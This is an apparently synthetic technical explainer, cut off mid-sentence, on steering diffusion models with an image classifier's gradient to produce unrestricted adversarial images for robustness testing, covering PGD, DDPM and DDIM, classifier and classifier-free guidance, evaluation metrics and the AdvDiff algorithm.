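# Steering diffusion models with a classifier's gradient to generate adversarial images

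## Unrestricted adversarial images, diffusion models and classifier guidance

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image built so that the classifier mislabels it but a person easily recognizes it. People test classifiers with these images because accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to how a classifier behaves when someone is trying to make it fail.

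The older way to make an adversarial image is to add a small amount of computed noise to a photograph. A newer way is to generate the whole image. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, and an attacker can use the classifier's gradient (the direction in pixel space that raises a label's probability fastest) to guide those steps. The finished image may look like a mushroom to people but get some other label from the classifier. Below, the target classifier is the one under test, the true label is the class a person would give the image, and the adversarial label is the wrong class the attacker steers toward.

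### Adversarial examples with and without a distance limit

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, wrote down both kinds of adversarial example formally. Let $f$ be the classifier and $o$ an "oracle", a function that stands for human judgement and has a value only on the set $\mathcal{O}$ of images that look realistic to people. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a set of labelled test photographs. The distance-bounded kind is then

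$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : \exists\, x' \in \mathcal{T},\ \|x-x'\| \le \epsilon,\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

In words: somewhere within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ there is a test photograph that the classifier gets right, people give both images the same label, and the classifier gets $x$ wrong. The unrestricted kind keeps only the last part:

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

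Song and colleagues illustrate the difference with traffic signs. An attacker limited to perturbations can put stickers on an existing stop sign, while an unrestricted attacker can also make a new sign in a different font or a smaller size, as long as people still read it as a stop sign.

The distance limit also kept the true label clear, since an image $x$ that is almost identical to a photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Without the limit, the attacker has to make sure that $x$ has the intended true label, and the tester has to check that it does.

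Papers differ somewhat on what "unrestricted" excludes. Song and colleagues require the image to look realistic, which rules out patterns of static that a classifier labels as an ostrich. *NatADiff* (Collins, Vice and colleagues, 2025) defines the unconstrained set over all inputs the classifier accepts, realistic or not. The narrower definition is more useful for judging a robustness test, so "unrestricted adversarial example" here means a misclassified image that keeps its true label for people.

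A description of an attack must also state what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, as Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) define it in their ordering of adversary knowledge in *SoK*, the attacker has the target classifier's parameters. Weaker attackers can only send queries and read back scores or labels. An attacker with the parameters can compute the gradient of any output with respect to any pixel, which the methods in question require. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also separate targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong label, from untargeted attacks, for which any wrong label will do.

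### One step of PGD

The standard white-box attack within a distance limit is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Madry and colleagues introduced. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the update as

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^k} J(\theta, x^{k}, y_{\text{true}})\right)\right).$$

Here $J$ is the classifier's loss on the true label, which is large when the classifier gives that label a low probability. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current image and keeps only its signs, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$. The operator $\Pi$ then projects the result back into the permitted region $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)$ around the starting image by moving any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from its starting value back to that limit.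 A common limit is $\epsilon = 8/255$, which lets a pixel value on the usual scale of 0 to 255 change by at most 8. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead steps downhill on the loss for the adversarial label.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes PGD for any $L_p$ norm with $p$ from 1 to infinity. For Euclidean distance ($p=2$), the attacker usually divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. The version in *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) only clips the image to the legal pixel range after each step, without projecting it back within a distance limit, so only the step size and number of steps limit how far the image moves. A method described as using PGD therefore may not have enforced a distance limit.

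### Searching a GAN for misclassified images

Before diffusion models were good enough, Song and colleagues generated their images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a random vector $z$, the latent code, and a label into an image in a single pass. They used a variant called the AC-GAN, which also has an auxiliary classifier trained alongside the generator. The attack fixes a source label, draws a random code $z^0$, and adjusts $z$ to reduce a loss with three terms. The first term falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the adversarial label. The second penalises any coordinate of $z$ that differs from $z^0$ by more than a small margin, mostly to stop the search from repeatedly producing the same image. The third falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident in the source label, which is meant to keep the image's true label unchanged.

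The images were not made from labelled photographs, so Song and colleagues paid people to check their labels. Five workers labelled each image, the majority decided, and workers could choose "N/A" if the image was illegible. One test used handwritten digits and a certified defence, a classifier with a mathematical proof that perturbations up to $\epsilon = 0.1$ can succeed on at most 5.8% of images. People confirmed the intended digit in 88.8% of the generated images, but in only 57.3% of those meant to show a 1. All of these images fooled the classifier by construction, so the percentages measure how often the images kept their intended label. Song and colleagues point out that the result does not break the proof, because the proof does not cover images of this kind.

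The images were also fairly easy to spot. When annotators saw a real image beside one generated to attack that defence, they picked out the generated one 78.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Perturbed images with a similar success rate were easier to spot, at 87.6%. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, attribute the loss of quality to the way GANs learn. The generator is trained only on codes drawn from a standard normal distribution, so it never learns to render codes that a classifier's gradient has pushed elsewhere. The code also has few dimensions compared with the image, so a small push changes much of the image at once. The result can be a distorted picture or a flipped label, where the image really does show the adversarial class and the classifier is right. Dai, Liang and Xiao argue for this explanation more than they measure it, and they are proposing a replacement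 method, but the figures for the digit 1 fit it.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model generates an image over many steps, each of which makes only a small change. Most of the attack literature builds on the version in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), usually abbreviated DDPM. DDPM has a forward process, which adds noise to images and involves no learning, and a reverse process, which a neural network learns.

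The forward process takes an image $x_0$ and adds Gaussian noise in $T$ steps:

$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\left(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t \mathbf{I}\right).$$

The numbers $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_T$ are the noise schedule. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$ and let $\beta_t$ rise in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. Since a sum of Gaussians is Gaussian, one can jump straight to any step. With $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t = \alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$,

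$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\mathbf{I}).$$

With this schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.28 and the noise a weight of 0.96 halfway through, at $t=500$. At $t=1000$ the image's weight is about 0.006, so $x_T$ is practically pure noise.

Training is simple. Pick an image, a step $t$ and some noise $\varepsilon$, mix them by the formula above, and ask a network $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ to recover the noise; the loss is the squared error $\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. A network that can estimate the noise can also estimate the clean image, by rearranging the same formula:

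$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Early in the reverse process this estimate is blurry, and several attacks make use of it anyway.

To generate, one draws $x_T$ from a standard normal distribution and applies the denoising step $T$ times. Each step is a draw from a Gaussian with mean

$$\mu_\theta(x_t,t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)$$

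and variance $\sigma_t^2$, so that $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z$ with fresh noise $z$, except at the very last step, which adds none. Ho and colleagues tried $\sigma_t^2 = \beta_t$ and the slightly smaller $\tilde\beta_t = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\beta_t$ and found little between them.

Generating one image is slow when it takes a thousand passes through a large network. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that a network trained this way also supports a deterministic step (DDIM), which computes the estimate $\hat{x}_0$ and mixes it with the predicted noise at a lower noise level, without adding random noise. The training loss depends only on how noisy $x_t$ is, not on the path that led there, so the sampler can use a small subset of the steps. This made sampling 10 to 50 times faster in their tests.

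### Classifier guidance

A model trained this way produces images of whatever its training set contained. To generate images of a particular class, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used the gradient of a classifier $p_\phi(y \mid x_t)$ to nudge each denoising step. The adversarial methods use the same formula, so they also rely on its approximations, which the derivation shows.

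The aim is to draw $x_{t-1}$ given both the current image $x_t$ and a label $y$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, y) = Z\, p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\, p_\phi(y \mid x_{t-1}),$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. (Strictly, the last factor should also depend on $x_t$. But $x_t$ is only $x_{t-1}$ with more noise on top, so it carries no further information about the label.) The first factor is the ordinary denoising step, a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. Its logarithm is

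$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(x_{t-1}-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x_{t-1}-\mu) + C.$$

The second factor is a neural network, and nobody can sample from the product exactly. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore replaced the classifier's log-probability with a straight-line approximation around the mean:

$$\log p_\phi(y \mid x_{t-1}) \approx \log p_\phi(y \mid \mu) + (x_{t-1}-\mu)^\top g, \qquad g = \nabla_{x}\log p_\phi(y \mid x)\big|_{x=\mu}.$$

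Adding the two logarithms and completing the square gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(x_{t-1}-\mu-\Sigma g)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_{t-1}-\mu-\Sigma g) + C',$$

which is again a Gaussian with variance $\Sigma$. Only the mean has moved, by variance times gradient. With a guidance scale $s$ in front, the guided step is

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu + s\,\Sigma g,\ \Sigma).$$

The straight-line approximation is good when the classifier's log-probability bends little over the distance of one step, so it works better with many small steps than with fewer, larger ones. The effect of the gradient also depends on $\Sigma$. With $\sigma_t^2=\beta_t$ on the schedule of Ho and colleagues, a gradient of the same size moves the image 200 times as far at the first denoising step as at the last. Implementations also differ slightly from the derivation. Dhariwal and Nichol's own pseudocode takes the gradient at $x_t$ rather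 than at $\mu$, and Dai and colleagues leave out $\Sigma$ when they restate the formula. A guidance scale copied from one paper may therefore not suit the version used in another.

DDIM draws nothing at random, so there is no Gaussian whose mean could shift. There the gradient goes into the predicted noise instead:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t) - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y \mid x_t),$$

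and the sampler carries on with $\hat\varepsilon$ as if the network had predicted it. The reasoning is that $-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ estimates the gradient of $\log p(x_t)$, and the log-probability of an image together with its label is a sum, so the gradients add.

Classifier guidance works as intended only with a suitably trained classifier. Dhariwal and Nichol trained theirs on ImageNet images with the same noise as the diffusion model's training images, because the classifier must give a useful gradient at every step, including those at which the image is mostly noise. An attack normally targets an off-the-shelf classifier without that training. Collins and colleagues note that guidance from such a classifier tends to produce coherent images that receive the requested label but don't show the requested class.

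A milder form of the same problem appeared even with the specially trained classifier. With $s=1$ and a diffusion model trained without labels, the classifier gave the finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, but they did not look like that class. Raising $s$ to 10 brought the probability near 100%, and the images then did look like the class. Multiplying the gradient by $s$ is equivalent to replacing $p(y \mid x)$ with $p(y \mid x)^s$, suitably normalised, which concentrates the sampling on images that the classifier assigns to the class with high probability. Dhariwal and Nichol remark that they could raise the scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples. They treated a mismatch between the classifier's label and the visible class as a defect, whereas adversarial guidance methods such as AdvDiff produce it deliberately, by putting the target classifier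 and the adversarial label into the same formula.

### Guidance without a classifier

Most of these attacks also need a way to hold the picture to its true label, and for that they commonly rely on a method with no classifier in it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a conditional and an unconditional diffusion model jointly. In practice one network serves as both, and an empty label $\emptyset$ switches it to unconditional prediction. At each step the sampler runs both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

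$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, \emptyset) + w\,\big(\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, \emptyset)\big).$$

This acts like guidance because, by Bayes' rule, $\log p(y \mid x)$ equals $\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x)$ up to a constant. The difference between the two predictions therefore serves as the gradient of a classifier that is implicit in the diffusion model.

Two conventions for $w$ are in use. In the formula above, $w=1$ gives plain conditional sampling and values above 1 add guidance. The other convention writes $\tilde\varepsilon = (1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,\emptyset)$, where $w=0$ gives plain conditional sampling. Dai and colleagues use the first in their text and the second in their algorithm, so their value of $w$ is ambiguous unless it is clear which formula it refers to.

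Classifier-free guidance generally gives better images, and *Generative Models* (2026) offers a reason that is relevant to adversarial images. A classifier can ignore most of an image and still predict the label correctly, so its gradient need not improve the parts it ignores, whereas a conditional diffusion model has to account for the whole image. Although the results often look better, both kinds of guidance lose the usual guarantee that sampling converges because, as Collins and colleagues point out, the forward process could not have produced the guided distribution from images of the class.

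### Measuring success and image quality

The attack success rate is the share of generated images to which the target classifier gives a wrong label, or the chosen wrong label in a targeted attack. Papers differ in how they determine the true label. Song and colleagues counted an image only when people confirmed its label. Many evaluations assume that the image shows the class requested from the generator and count a different prediction as a success.

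FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images. One passes both sets through a standard network (Inception-V3), takes the mean $m$ and covariance $S$ of the resulting features for each set, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(S_1 + S_2 - 2(S_1 S_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID means that the generated images are statistically closer to the reference images. The value depends on which reference images are used. The DDPM model of Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 5.24 against its test images. FID values from different papers are comparable only when the papers use the same reference images and the same code to compute FID.

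FID mixes two things that precision and recall keep apart. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space occupied by real ones, and so measures realism. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones, which makes it a measure of variety. Dhariwal and Nichol's results on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels show how guidance trades one for the other:

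| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the class-conditional model, raising the guidance scale from 1 to 10 makes the images more realistic, as measured by precision, but roughly doubles the FID because the images become much less varied. A set of adversarial images with a poor FID may therefore contain unrealistic images, or realistic ones that are too similar to each other.

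The remaining two measures compare one image with another. SSIM, the structural similarity index, slides a small window over both images and compares their brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark. Identical images score 1. LPIPS, learned perceptual image patch similarity, feeds both images to a trained network and takes a weighted distance between their internal features, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. A lower LPIPS means the images are more alike. Both measures need a reference image, so they suit attacks that start from a photograph. For an image generated from noise, the closest substitute is the image the same model produces from the same noise without adversarial guidance.

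## Fixing the true label with a conditional model, an unconditional model or a photograph

Judging whether a classifier has mislabeled an image requires a true label from a source other than the classifier. For images with no original photograph to provide that label, *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) proposes taking it from the generative model.

That proposal changes the definition of an error. Song and colleagues defined an error as a disagreement between human judgement and the classifier, $o(x) \neq f(x)$. Dai and colleagues define their adversarial examples as images from a generator $\mathcal{G}$ for which $y \neq f(x)$, where $y$ is the label the attacker requested. The two definitions agree when the generator produces an image of the requested class, but the second also counts images whose true label has flipped from $y$ and which the classifier labels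 correctly.

### Three sources for the label

A class-conditional diffusion model takes the label as an input. AdvDiff uses this kind of model, as does *AdvDiffuser*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, which can also start from a reference photograph. Song and colleagues argued that if their GAN's generator is good enough, people will very probably give its images the requested label, and the case for trusting the label requested from a diffusion model is the same. They also hoped that their auxiliary classifier would be "relatively uncorrelated" with the target classifier. Any source of the true label needs that property. If a conditional model confuses two breeds of terrier in the same way as the target classifier, the requested label and the classifier's label will agree even though both are wrong.

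Readers can't easily tell from published success rates how often a conditional model fails to show the requested class. Collins and colleagues ran plain adversarial guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, with the class name as the prompt and random adversarial labels. The gradient came from one classifier, ResNet-50. A much larger classifier, ViT-H, which was not used in generation, still mislabelled 25.8% of the images, compared with 10.9% of ordinary photographs. Some of that gap may come from errors that carry over from one classifier to another, and some from images that never showed the requested class. A control set generated from the same prompts and starting noise, but without the adversarial gradient, would help to separate the two.

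An unconditional model supplies no label. If an attacker steers one toward "corgi" with the target classifier's gradient, the procedure is ordinary classifier guidance and uses the same formula. Ho and Salimans remarked that one can interpret classifier guidance as a gradient-based attack on the classifier. Dhariwal and Nichol found that whether the images look like corgis depends on the guidance scale. A high rate of "corgi" labels from the classifier can therefore mean many errors or none. An unconditional model can still produce candidates for a robustness test, but a person has to label every one.

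The last option is to start from a labelled photograph. The attacker adds noise to it, or runs the deterministic sampler backwards to find the noise that would reproduce it, and then denoises with adversarial guidance. The dataset supplies the true label, and the attacker can check beforehand that the classifier gets the original right, so that any later error comes from the attack. Diff-PGD uses an unconditional model with the photograph. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also gives the diffusion model the original class as a prompt, so the photograph and the prompt both help keep the image true to its label.

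Starting from a photograph fixes the true label only if enough of the photograph remains after noise is added. An attack that starts from a fully noised photograph is practically generating an image from scratch, so with an unconditional model, nothing would fix the label.

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, put the photograph and the classifier into one formula:

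$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid \tilde y)\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}}).$$

The "victim distribution" $p_{\text{vic}}$ gives high probability to images that the target classifier assigns the adversarial label $\tilde y$, and the "distance distribution" $p_{\text{dis}}$ gives high probability to images close to the photograph $x_{\text{ori}}$. If closeness means squared Euclidean distance, $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a Gaussian centred on the photograph. Zhang and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a diffusion model fine-tuned on that single photograph, which allows large pixel changes as long as the result is a plausible variation of the same picture. This constraint is looser than a distance limit, and it depends on people agreeing that the images to which the fine-tuned model gives high probability are variations of the photograph.

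### The combined score

With a conditional model, the attacker wants an image that shows $y$ and gets the label $\tilde y$. The gradient of a log-probability with respect to the image is called the score, and Bayes' rule splits the required score exactly:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid y, \tilde y) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid y) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p(\tilde y \mid x_t, y).$$

The conditional diffusion model estimates the first term on the right. The last term involves the probability that the classifier will call the finished image $\tilde y$, given the noisy image and the fact that it shows $y$. The target classifier cannot provide this, because its only input is an image. The methods therefore leave $y$ out of the last term and multiply by a guidance scale $s$:

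$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \bar p(x_t \mid y, \tilde y) = -\frac{\tilde\varepsilon(x_t, y)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} + s\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p_f(\tilde y \mid x_t),$$

where $\tilde\varepsilon$ is the noise prediction with classifier-free guidance toward $y$, and $p_f$ is the target classifier's probability. The bar over $p$ marks the guided distribution.

Leaving out $y$ is correct if the true label and the adversarial label are independent given the noisy image. Collins and colleagues state this assumption when they restate AdvDiff. Dai and colleagues don't mention it in their derivation, where they condition on the adversarial label alone and insert the conditional model's mean at the end.

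The assumption holds for a finished image because the classifier computes its probabilities from the pixels, so knowing the true label adds nothing once the pixels are fixed. It fails for a noisy image. If a half-noised picture could turn out to be a mushroom or a bowl, learning that it is a mushroom makes the classifier far more likely to label the finished picture "mushroom", because the classifier is usually right. The assumption is therefore worse for accurate classifiers, which are the ones most worth testing.

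The same difficulty arises in ordinary image generation. *Diffusion Models with Double Guidance* (2025) shows that two labels are generally not independent given the noisy image, so adding their separate gradients gives a biased score. *CoInD* (2025) traces part of the problem to training, where the diffusion model learns each attribute along with whatever accompanied it in the data. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) adds that multiplying two distributions at every noise level does not produce samples from their product, though the images can still be good. These papers don't study attacks, but the same algebra applies.

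### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each "image" is a single number. Negatives come from a normal distribution with mean $-2$ and variance 1, positives come from one with mean $2$ and variance 1, and the two classes are equally common. People divide the classes at 0, the best possible boundary, but the target classifier divides them at $-0.5$. By human judgement, its errors are the numbers between $-0.5$ and 0, which it labels positive.

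An attacker with an unconditional model samples from everything that the classifier calls positive. Write $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function. A negative exceeds $-0.5$ with probability $1-\Phi(1.5) = 0.067$, and a positive does so with probability $\Phi(2.5) = 0.994$. The share of negatives among the draws is

$$\frac{0.067}{0.067+0.994} \approx 6\%.$$

The other 94% are positives with the correct label. Every draw has the label the attacker wanted, and hardly any is an error.

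A conditional model restricts the draws to negatives, again above $-0.5$. Now the requested label is negative and the classifier's label is positive every time, which makes the attack success rate 100% by construction. But a draw from the negative class can also land above 0, where it looks positive to people:

$$\frac{P(x > 0 \mid \text{negative})}{P(x > -0.5 \mid \text{negative})} = \frac{1-\Phi(2)}{1-\Phi(1.5)} = \frac{0.0228}{0.0668} \approx 34\%.$$

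About a third of the successes are flipped labels, even though the generator samples the negative class perfectly. The flips occur because the attacker looks for unusual negatives that the classifier labels positive, and many of those resemble positives. A better diffusion model would not remove these flips.

A photograph helps more the closer it keeps the draws to it. If the photograph is at $-1$ and the distances are normally distributed around it with standard deviation 0.5, the share of flips among the successes falls to $(1-\Phi(2))/(1-\Phi(1)) \approx 14\%$. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the share is about 0.1%, but only 2% of the unguided draws fool the classifier.

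The example also gives a way to check the independence assumption with numbers. Add noise until the clean value has a weight of 0.32, and look at the centre of the noised negatives, $x_t = -0.63$. If one knows that the clean value is negative, the chance that the classifier will call it positive is 6%. If one ignores the label, the chance is 35%. What steers the sampler is the gradient of the log-probability, which comes to 0.82 instead of the correct 0.67. That looks like a tolerable error until one asks where the 0.82 comes from. About nine-tenths of it comes from raising the chance that the clean value really is positive. Leaving out $y$ therefore makes the push somewhat too strong and points it mostly at the wrong thing, namely genuine members of the adversarial class. (This assumes a classifier that handles noise perfectly. Collins and colleagues show theirs an estimate of the clean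 image made with the requested label, which brings some of the missing information back.)

In the example on a line, a point can get a positive label only by becoming more like a positive. A real image has thousands of pixels, and invisible changes to them can often fool an ordinary classifier without changing the true label. How much of the adversarial class appears in the picture depends on the classifier. Zhang and colleagues drew samples from the victim distribution alone for classifiers of handwritten digits. The samples were indistinct shapes when the classifier was trained normally, but clearly legible digits of the adversarial class when it was trained on adversarial examples. When they combined such a distribution with a photograph, the results showed traces of both digits.

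A more robust classifier's gradient carries more of the adversarial class's visible content, so attacks on it should change the image's true label more often at the same success rate. Counting those images as successful attacks would then understate its robustness in comparisons with other classifiers.

### Targeted and untargeted guidance

Targeted guidance raises the probability of the adversarial label by adding $s\nabla \log p_f(\tilde y \mid x_t)$ to the score. Untargeted guidance lowers the probability of the true label by adding $-s\nabla \log p_f(y \mid x_t)$, without specifying which wrong label should replace it. Dai and colleagues tried both and found that targeted guidance worked better. Untargeted guidance gave worse images, which they attribute to sampling away from a label, since this does not follow the normal diffusion process.

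The one-dimensional example suggests a more specific reason. Suppose the classifier's probability is smooth, $p_f(\text{positive} \mid x) = 1/(1+e^{-4(x+0.5)})$, with the steepness of an ideal classifier and the same misplaced boundary. At a typical negative, $x=-2$, the targeted gradient is 3.99 and the untargeted one is 0.01. At $x=2$ the sizes are reversed. The targeted gradient is therefore strong while the classifier is still right and fades once it errs, whereas the untargeted gradient reaches full strength after the attack has succeeded.

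At a guidance scale of 1, targeted guidance means sampling from the negative class's density multiplied by $p_f(\text{positive} \mid x)$. Numerical integration gives the classifier's positive label to 61% of the draws, and 42% of those lie above 0. Untargeted guidance means dividing the same density by $p_f(\text{negative} \mid x)$, and here the algebra comes out exactly:

$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(x; -2, 1)}{p_f(\text{negative} \mid x)} = \mathcal{N}(x; -2, 1) + e^2\, \mathcal{N}(x; 2, 1).$$

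Since $e^2 \approx 7.4$, about 88% of the draws come from the positive class. The success rate rises to 88%, and 98% of the successes are flipped labels. Results will seldom be this bad with image classifiers, for the reason already given, but the untargeted push has no natural stopping point there either. AdvDiffuser adds one by stopping its attack within each denoising step as soon as the classifier's label differs from the true one.

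Another way to avoid the problem is to run a targeted attack and choose the target automatically. Song and colleagues suggested raising whichever wrong class the classifier currently finds most likely. Chen, Cheng and colleagues do this at every query and, once the classifier errs, keep its current wrong label as the target. Collins and colleagues choose the target once, before generation, as the class whose name is closest to the true one according to CLIP, a model that places text and images in a common space. All three count any wrong label as a success, so their results belong with the untargeted ones even though the gradient has a target. A nearby class is easier to reach, but testers should probably also expect more disputed labels, because turning one breed of terrier into another takes a smaller visible change than turning a terrier into a teapot.

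Chen, Cheng and colleagues ran into this in one variant, where the diffusion model adds its own guidance toward the runner-up class. When the guidance scale is large, features of that class can appear in the picture. Their alternative is to search for a small change to the original prompt's numerical encoding, which lowers the classifier's accuracy while altering the picture less visibly.

The two kinds of guidance need the true label at different times. Untargeted guidance needs the true label $y$ before the first step, because $y$ is in the gradient. A conditional model or a photograph provides it, but an unconditional model started from noise does not. One might substitute the classifier's own prediction. Chen, Gao and colleagues describe $y$ as the predicted label at one point, though their algorithm takes the true label as an input. The two are the same for a photograph that the classifier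 gets right. For an image it already gets wrong, moving away from the prediction may only correct the mistake. Targeted guidance needs only the adversarial label $\tilde y$ to run, so it works with an unconditional model and will return images that the classifier gives that label. Deciding which of those images are errors still requires the true label, which the unconditional model does not provide.

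## Adding the classifier's gradient at each step in AdvDiff

AdvDiff applies the classifier-guidance formula with the target classifier and the adversarial label, while classifier-free guidance keeps steering the image toward its true label. It uses an existing conditional diffusion model without further training. Dai and colleagues add the target classifier's gradient after each denoising step. Once an image is finished, they also use the gradient to adjust the starting noise for another attempt.

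### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a true label $y$, an adversarial label $\tilde y$, two guidance scales $s$ and $a$, and a number of passes $N$. With DDPM, the sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, the procedure is:

1. Draw the starting noise $x_T$ from a standard normal distribution.
2. At step $t$, predict the noise with classifier-free guidance toward the true label, $\tilde\varepsilon_t = (1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,\emptyset)$.
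3. Take an ordinary denoising step with that prediction, $x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t,y) + \sigma_t z$.
4. Give $x_{t-1}$ to the target classifier and move it along the gradient: $$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log p_f(\tilde y \mid x_{t-1}).$$
5. Continue from $x^*_{t-1}$ until the image $x_0$ is finished, and keep it if the classifier labels it $\tilde y$.
6. Move the starting noise, $x_T \leftarrow x_T + a\,\bar\sigma_T^2\,\nabla_{x_0}\log p_f(\tilde y \mid x_0)$, and go back to step 2, for $N$ passes in all.

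The printed algorithm omits the assignment that carries $x^*_{t-1}$ into the next step, so an implementer has to add it. The algorithm also runs all $N$ passes, even after one produces an image that fools the classifier, and returns the last such image.

With $N=10$, each run gets ten tries. If the tries were independent and each had a 25% chance of success, 94% of runs would succeed. For a fair comparison with a single-pass attack, both methods need the same number of tries.

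### How the step follows from classifier guidance

In *Supplementary Materials for AdvDiff*, Dai, Liang and Xiao follow the derivation of classifier guidance, but replace the class that the image should show with the adversarial label. The result is again a Gaussian with a shifted mean, $\mu + \sigma_t^2 g$, where $g$ is the gradient of $\log p(\tilde y \mid x_{t-1})$ at $\mu$. An ordinary denoising step draws $\mu + \sigma_t z$, so the sampler can take that step first and add $\sigma_t^2 g$ afterwards. Dai and colleagues insert the scale $s$ in the final line without deriving it.

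The algorithm takes the gradient at $x_{t-1}$, which contains the step's fresh noise, rather than at $\mu$. Dai and colleagues argue that the two points are close enough. This holds for a smooth classifier because the gradients at the two points differ by an amount of order $\sigma_t$. The move is of order $\sigma_t^2$, and the choice of point changes it only by order $\sigma_t^3$, which becomes negligible in comparison as the steps get finer.

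Replacing the noise-trained classifier has a larger effect. In the derivation, $p(\tilde y \mid x_{t-1})$ is the probability that the finished image will get the label $\tilde y$, given its current noisy state. A classifier trained on noised images estimates a probability of this kind, because its training pairs each noised image with the label of the clean one. AdvDiff instead uses $p_f$, the probability that the target classifier assigns to $\tilde y$ when applied directly to the noisy image. Dai and colleagues substitute $p_f$ between two lines of the derivation without comment. The two probabilities match at the last step, where $x_{t-1}$ is the finished image, but can differ greatly when the image is noisy.

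The earlier one-dimensional example shows how far the classifier's gradient at a noised value can be from the correct one. The smooth classifier has its boundary at $-0.5$, and the noised value is $x_t = -0.63$, in which the clean value has a weight of 0.32. For a clean value known to be negative, the correct gradient is 0.57. Applying the classifier directly to $-0.63$ gives 2.51, more than four times as much. The classifier treats $-0.63$ as a clean value just below its boundary, but it is actually a typical negative value, around $-2$, that the noising has shrunk.

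The factor $\sigma_t^2$ makes this worse because it shrinks as denoising proceeds. For gradients of equal size, the classifier therefore changes the image most when it is mostly noise and least when it is clear enough to recognize. Dai and colleagues find early guidance ineffective and suggest training a separate classifier for noisy images. That classifier would have to reproduce the target's labels, including its mistakes. If it learned the true labels instead, its gradient would lead to images that really belong to the adversarial class.

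Collins and colleagues also point out that training on noised images is a form of adversarial training, and that without it, an ordinary classifier has many errors very close to natural images. The sampler can then satisfy both the diffusion model and the classifier by producing a natural-looking image with a small hidden perturbation, much like those PGD finds.

### Moving the starting noise

The second device, noise sampling guidance, takes its gradient at the finished image, where the target classifier has a clean input. To justify moving $x_T$ by that gradient, Dai and colleagues begin with

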